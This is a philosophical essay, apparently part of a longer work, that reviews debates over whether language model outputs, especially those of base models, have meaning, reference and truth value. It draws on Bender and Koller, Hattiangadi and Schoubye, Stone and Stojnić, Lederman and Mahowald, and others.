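"Nobody said this" and "this means nothing" are different claims, though people often treat them as one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to remind a child about a school test but accidentally texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse tests a patient at four. The doctor never meant to tell the nurse anything, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the message, and it would be bizarre to reply that its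 meaning was an illusion. The doctor did mean something by the words, though, so the example leaves open whether words can have a meaning when nobody meant anything by them.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

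M ⊆ E × I

People use expressions in a language to convey intents, such as a request to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Each expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener uses that meaning and what they know about the situation to work out the intent. On this view, a corpus of plain text contains the expressions but not the intents or the conventional meanings.

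In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus fails here, because useful advice would require connecting the words "bear" and "stick"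 with bears and sticks.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it generated, "You're not going to get away with this!" A large base model today would probably do better, since people have written plenty about bears. Bender and Koller expected more training text to be of limited help, because people constantly have new things to communicate and nobody can memorise a reply to each. This prediction looks weaker now that models routinely handle requests nobody has made before, although most models in use have had post-training.

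Bender and Koller's argument is about base models. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they exempt systems whose training includes more than form. They also consider a model trained on all the Java code shared on GitHub. This code includes tests that pair an input with the expected output, and they accept these pairs as partial evidence of what programs do. However, they think a developer would first have to equip the model to recognise the tests.

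Even if the octopus has learned no meanings, its messages may still have them. A clerk who knows no Finnish can copy out a Finnish exit sign, and the sign will still mean "exit". In Bender and Koller's story, A works out the conventional meaning of "Cool idea, great job!" and then wrongly attributes the praise to B. The message therefore has a conventional meaning, even though the octopus did not intend to praise the catapult. Unlike the octopus, which wants company, a base model has no wants on janus's account.

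In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) compare a language model to a parrot that strings pieces of language together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that the text's coherence comes from its readers, who are so used to finding intentions behind language that they find them here too. In their view, if one side of a conversation has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of understanding it is "an illusion".

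This is right about marta_k's thanks, which sound grateful although nobody was grateful. But readers don't supply all the coherence of the baking thread. If the network had learned from shuffled words, the reply would have been a jumble, and even a willing reader could not have got sourdough advice from it. Stone and Stojnić also point out that it is awkward to criticise a model without crediting its text with meaning. Instead of saying that an answer was false, a critic has to say that the model produced marks which readers tend to take for a false answer. They warn that the same reasoning could make human speech, starting with the doctor's message, seem meaningful only because its audience reads meaning into it.

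### A poem left by the waves

Literary theorists were arguing about text without an author long before chatbots. In the best-known example, from Knapp and Michaels's *Against Theory* (1982), a walker finds the first verse of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" written in the sand. A wave then washes in and leaves the second verse below the first. The walker may now suspect that the sea is alive or that Wordsworth is haunting it; otherwise, the marks must be an accident. Pettersson notes that Knapp and Michaels apparently got the idea from P. D. Juhl, who had discussed texts typed by a monkey or worn into a rock by erosion.

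Knapp and Michaels argue that if the marks are an accident, they only resemble words and are not a poem. The walker who read the first verse as poetry was already assuming an author, perhaps without noticing. On this view, a text means what its author intended, so a text without an author has no meaning.

If Petra's discarded replies are like the second verse, then "Sourdough contains both yeast and bacteria" has no meaning either. They differ, though, because the wave's marks match English only by coincidence. The sea would have moved the sand the same way if English had never existed, whereas a base model trained on Finnish produces Finnish. If bakers had always written that a hungry starter smells of mint, the reply to marta_k would probably have mentioned mint.

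The beach example shows that looking like English isn't enough for meaning. It doesn't show that meaning requires an intention, because the wave lacks both an intention and any connection with the people who use English. A base model has that connection even if it lacks an intention.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that the intention is essential. Their argument has two premises:

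1. The outputs of a language model have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to argue that meaning requires intentions. In one example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, "bat" meant the animal, as she intended, even though the equipment was the more natural interpretation. Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses, and only the speaker's intention seems to settle which.

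Many sentences have no such ambiguity, so they add a more general argument. Marks have no meaning in themselves, and a given string could mean something in infinitely many possible languages. Even between real varieties of English, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car or footwear. A speaker therefore has to intend to follow one set of conventions. She can't mean just anything she likes. In Toronto, for example, she can't mean the boot of a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to think of a car. She doesn't need a theory about conventions, because the intention can be implicit, as when a child says "bat" because of their concept of the animal.

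Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions, based on how they process text. Tokens are often not units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training rewards predicting tokens, so any resulting intention would be an intention to predict. They also compare a model with a person who gives directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. The person remembers the route and then chooses among wordings that all express it, whereas a model draws from possible next tokens that may lead to quite different answers.

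Nearly all of this concerns pretraining and sampling, so it applies to base models at least as well as to chatbots. The comparison with giving directions fits base models especially well, since the baker told marta_k to feed her starter in one sample and could have told her to throw it away in another.

The point about "bat" is weaker. The code for the word is the same at the input, but the network then combines it with information from the surrounding text. In Stone and Stojnić's example, training separates a network's internal states for the two senses of "racket", because "tennis" and "serve" tend to appear near the word in one sense and "din" and "banging" in the other. The studies they cite examined BERT, an older Google network pretrained on text, so the effect doesn't depend on training as an assistant.

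This comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, because they take an implicit intention to be a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker goes on to say. They could reply that the network's states represent which words occur together, not animals or sports equipment. To answer them, we would need a theory of what makes an internal state about bats. Most of their opponents leave the matter open and instead deny that a text needs such an intention to have meaning.

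If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the words, and call the result "ersatz meaning". A reader who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets a sentence about bats, will take "bats" to mean the animals because that makes the sentence relevant and likely to be informative. Their account resembles Mallory's fictionalism, in which readers imagine a character who says the words.

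### Getting the word wrong

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably don't have communicative intentions, but they deny that words need such intentions to be meaningful, even when people speak. Their evidence starts with slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat". In psychologists' models of speech, a concept activates a network of related words and the speaker says the most active one, which is sometimes the wrong one. The speaker then uses the word "bat" without intending to.

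Stone and Stojnić hold that which word somebody has used depends on the item their language system selected and on the history linking that item to the word's origin, not on their intention. For example, "racket" is two words with the same spelling. The word for the tennis racket goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

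A word then carries its ordinary meaning. If a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats", the answer is false and loses the point. Nobody would call it meaningless or say that "rats" meant cats here. Stone and Stojnić draw a comparison with a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although the program does not intend to follow the rules.

The case of Sita and the bat fits this account too. Her language system presumably selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. The example therefore doesn't show that an intention was needed as well as the selection.

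Pronouns are harder, because a word like "it" has no fixed reference. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and Stanley if it describes a parallel event. They also use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers can easily guess that "her" is meant to be Thatcher, but the sentence still sounds wrong to them, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If a pronoun simply referred to whoever the speaker recognisably meant, the sentence should sound fine.

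Stone and Stojnić write about chatbots, and their reasons for denying that chatbots have intentions concern the reward models that developers use in post-training. A base model has had no such training, but that gives it no better claim to communicative intentions. Their positive account of meaning depends on how networks acquire and select words in pretraining, and it even covers a simple program that finds passages in a corpus and stitches paraphrases of them together. On this account, most words in a base model's continuation should therefore have meaning.

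One difficulty is that random sampling picks a word without picking which of its meanings applies. Suppose that after "We looked up and saw a", a base model gives "bat" a probability of 0.02. In the corpus, 70% of the sentences that continue this way are about the animal and 30% are about the equipment. If "bat" is drawn and the next word is "flapping", which has a probability of 0.1 after the animal and 0.001 after the equipment, the animal's share rises from 70% to over 99%. If the text stops at "bat", nothing may ever settle which kind it is, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem right that there is no fact about it. But this problem with "bat" in a short sentence doesn't extend to "yeast" in Petra's discarded reply.

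Another difficulty is that a text may be about something that doesn't exist. In the conversation that Stone and Stojnić analyse, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg what it would do with "those pieces", and the phrase referred to real essays. In "No, it's just hungry", the rules of discourse link "it" to marta_k's starter, but whoever typed the prompt made up marta_k, and her starter doesn't exist. The sentence can be true according to the text, as Lewis's theory of fiction allows, without being true of any actual starter. A general sentence about sourdough doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on any particular starter.

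### Peano and the aardvark

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) centers on the connection with English that the waves lacked. They ask only whether the words in a model's output refer to things, and set aside whether the model itself does. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the mind of the person using it.

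In one example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a sentence that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, although everything he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel better. He refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would have no such history.

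A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read would receive a name with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it is a mistake to say that models get only form, because those forms have histories of use that can fix what the words refer to, even if a model has no access to those histories. This answers the argument that the octopus couldn't refer to coconuts because it had never seen one. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm".

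Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need a light, implicit intention to use a name as the community does, but they deny that the speaker needs rich beliefs about Peano. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention, and they warn against asking more of models than of children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye press this point by quoting Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor. An intention may well be what keeps people using a name for its old bearer. But in a base model, pretraining favors the old use by raising the probability of the words that people actually wrote about Napoleon. The aardvark's owner had to decide to depart from that use, and no comparable decision occurs when a model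 continues a history of Waterloo.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is weaker for base models than for chatbots. It depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and their main evidence that it might is that systems like ChatGPT interact in ordinary ways. A base model, by contrast, also writes the other person's lines and the footer of the page. They note that Patrick Butlin, in a 2021 paper, accepted that chatbots can refer to things but not that plain language models can. But a base model's words have the same histories as a chatbot's, since both come from pretraining. If those histories are enough for the words to refer, even when the model doesn't belong to the community, the difference between base models and chatbots matters little.

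A base model might instead belong to many communities at once, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this could leave some of its words without a definite reference. For example, "football" means one game in Manchester and another in Toronto. Usually the preceding text determines which meaning applies, because a continuation of a Manchester fan site follows the site's usage as well as its style.

### Theories built for machines

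Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that philosophers have modelled their theories of meaning too closely on human speakers. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they propose that a system's word can denote the main causal source of the information the system received with that word in training. This proposal doesn't require anyone to intend anything, and it suits base models because it depends on training data rather than conversation.

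Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the main source of what the network has absorbed about the name, a letter about some other Muhammad's credit score would be about the boxer. The objection works only if the network treats every use of the name alike. Internal states that vary with the surrounding text could distinguish the boxer from, say, the prophet. They wouldn't identify a customer the base model made up, because that Muhammad isn't the source of anything in the corpus.

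In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever reject the premise that models lack intentions. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that knows things, wants things and makes assertions. Stone and Stojnić object that this does not explain what an intention would be in such a system.

The argument relies on people naturally explaining ChatGPT's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and aims, so it is the hardest of the replies to apply to base models. A base model can affirm the Moon landing when continuing text from one website and deny it when continuing text from another, which leaves people no single agent to credit with an opinion.

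### What a photocopy inherits

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, explains how text could have meaning even if the system that produced it has no beliefs or intentions. Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The copy still states that Shakespeare was born in 1564. It has derivative meaning, which it gets from what the biographer meant.

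Base models mostly produce new sentences, which aren't copies of anything. Lederman and Mahowald approach these through simpler programs. One draws single words at random from a corpus. Each word is a copy and can refer, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is a fluke, like writing left by the wind. Another program takes a sentence from the corpus and swaps the names. If it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program has preserved the structure that holds the words together.

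Grammar alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald give the example "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail," which is grammatical but makes no sense. They suggest that a model must pass on intelligibility from its training text to its output. A string is intelligible if somebody could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Their rough test is whether the model would produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Modern models seem to pass. Text can be meaningful without being true, as when a model gives Shakespeare's date of birth as 2023.

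The account also explains how the sentence about Celine Dion and Eurovision can be true even though apparently nobody in the training data had asserted it. The words have their usual meanings, and English speakers can understand the whole sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a particular page, while a model tracks only statistics. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a network trained on them would end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. They argue that the network therefore isn't sensitive to intelligibility.

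But in both communities, the people who wrote the training text can understand both it and the output. A photocopier would also treat an English page and an identical English* page alike, and each copy would mean what its original meant. The example shows that neither machine knows what the words mean, but Lederman and Mahowald never claimed that either does. Showing that a network fails their test would require a corpus that nobody could understand and a network that turned it into intelligible text.

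This half of their argument still relies on intentions, but they are those of the bakers and biographers, and the model doesn't need any of its own. It also applies directly to base models. Lederman and Mahowald say explicitly that models trained without human feedback produce meaningful text, and they criticise accounts on which only feedback from people could make that text meaningful.

### A new name for Marie Curie

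Some words can't have inherited their reference from anyone. Suppose a base model continues a quiz page on which each question describes a famous person under an invented name. The continuation reads: "Orla Finch was born in Warsaw in 1867, moved to Paris and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry." "Warsaw" and "Paris" can refer by inheritance, but "Orla Finch" can't if nobody in the corpus used that name for Marie Curie. The sentence still seems to be about her, and to be true.

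In a task set by Lederman and Mahowald, GPT-4 invented the name "Marion Starlight" for a figure of the French Revolution who became paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. In a second kind of case, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. If a base model draws a boat from slashes and dashes, calls it the Dotty Anne and adds that the Dotty Anne has two masts, a reader can check this by counting the masts. No earlier writer can have referred to this boat, because the drawing didn't exist yet.

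They then look for a person whose intention might supply the reference.

- The people who give feedback in post-training are one possibility, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without such feedback could do the task well enough too.
- The developers might intend the output to refer. But one team could build a model to measure the probabilities of sentences and another could build the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the second team's model produced names that refer. Developers often make a base model only as material for further training.
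- The person who writes the prompt might intend it, but a program could assemble the same prompt by chance.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. However, it threatens to give meaning to too much. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

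The difficulty disappears if the system has intentions of its own. On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for somebody, and a model with intentions could do the same. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least in the undemanding sense of interpretationism. They also have some sympathy for the more cautious view that most model text has derivative meaning but the new names don't refer to anyone.

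Stone and Stojnić hold that even a person's intention would not determine whom the text refers to. In their judgment, if a friend wrote the Marion Starlight text while thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary, and got the facts wrong, the text would still be about Robespierre, because he is the one it describes. The details about Orla Finch likewise single out Curie, so a reader can identify her without assuming that the network has any attitude towards her.

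An intention should matter more when the description is vague. If a quiz writer has Curie in mind and writes only "Orla Finch was a scientist from Warsaw", the answer is already Curie. With a base model, one could generate the answer line several times and see whether the name changes. It probably often would, since regenerated answers in the guessing games changed from a lamp to a car. Even the description of Marion Starlight may fit more than one person. Louis de Saint-Just was also on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre, so another run might have named him.

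New names are therefore weaker evidence of attitudes than they first appear. When the description fits only one person, it can determine whom the name refers to without an intention. When it fits several, there may be no fact about whom the model's text refers to. The surrounding text also matters. In a novel, the sentence about Orla Finch could introduce an invented scientist whose life resembles Curie's. A human writer would know whether they were writing a novel or a quiz, but a model's continuation is a quiz only because of the heading and the other questions.

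### False without a liar

If a continuation can have sentence meaning without a speaker, it can also be true or false without one. For example, a base model might continue an old trivia page with the false claim that the Great Wall is the only man-made structure visible from the Moon. Nobody has lied, because nobody was trying to deceive a reader, and nobody has made a mistake unless the network or the simulated writer has beliefs. The people who wrote earlier trivia pages may have been mistaken, but they didn't write this continuation.

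Two runs from the same prompt can also contradict each other without anyone having changed their mind. If one continuation includes the sentence "Sourdough contains bacteria" and the next includes "Sourdough contains only yeast," the first sentence is true and the second is false.

If nobody is speaking, a reader who believes a true sentence in the text can't rely on anybody's word for it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if model outputs aren't assertions, they aren't testimony, so it is unclear how people gain knowledge from them. Philosophers who think the outputs are meaningful face the same problem if nobody has asserted them. One possible answer is that readers can rely on a model much as they rely on a thermometer, by checking how often it is right about a given subject in a given kind of text.

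The dispute about meaning has less effect on how a reader checks a sentence. On Stone and Stojnić's view, "Sourdough contains both yeast and bacteria" is simply true, while on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view it is true only on the interpretation a reader pretends it has. Petra can test it the same way on either view, by putting some of her starter under a microscope.
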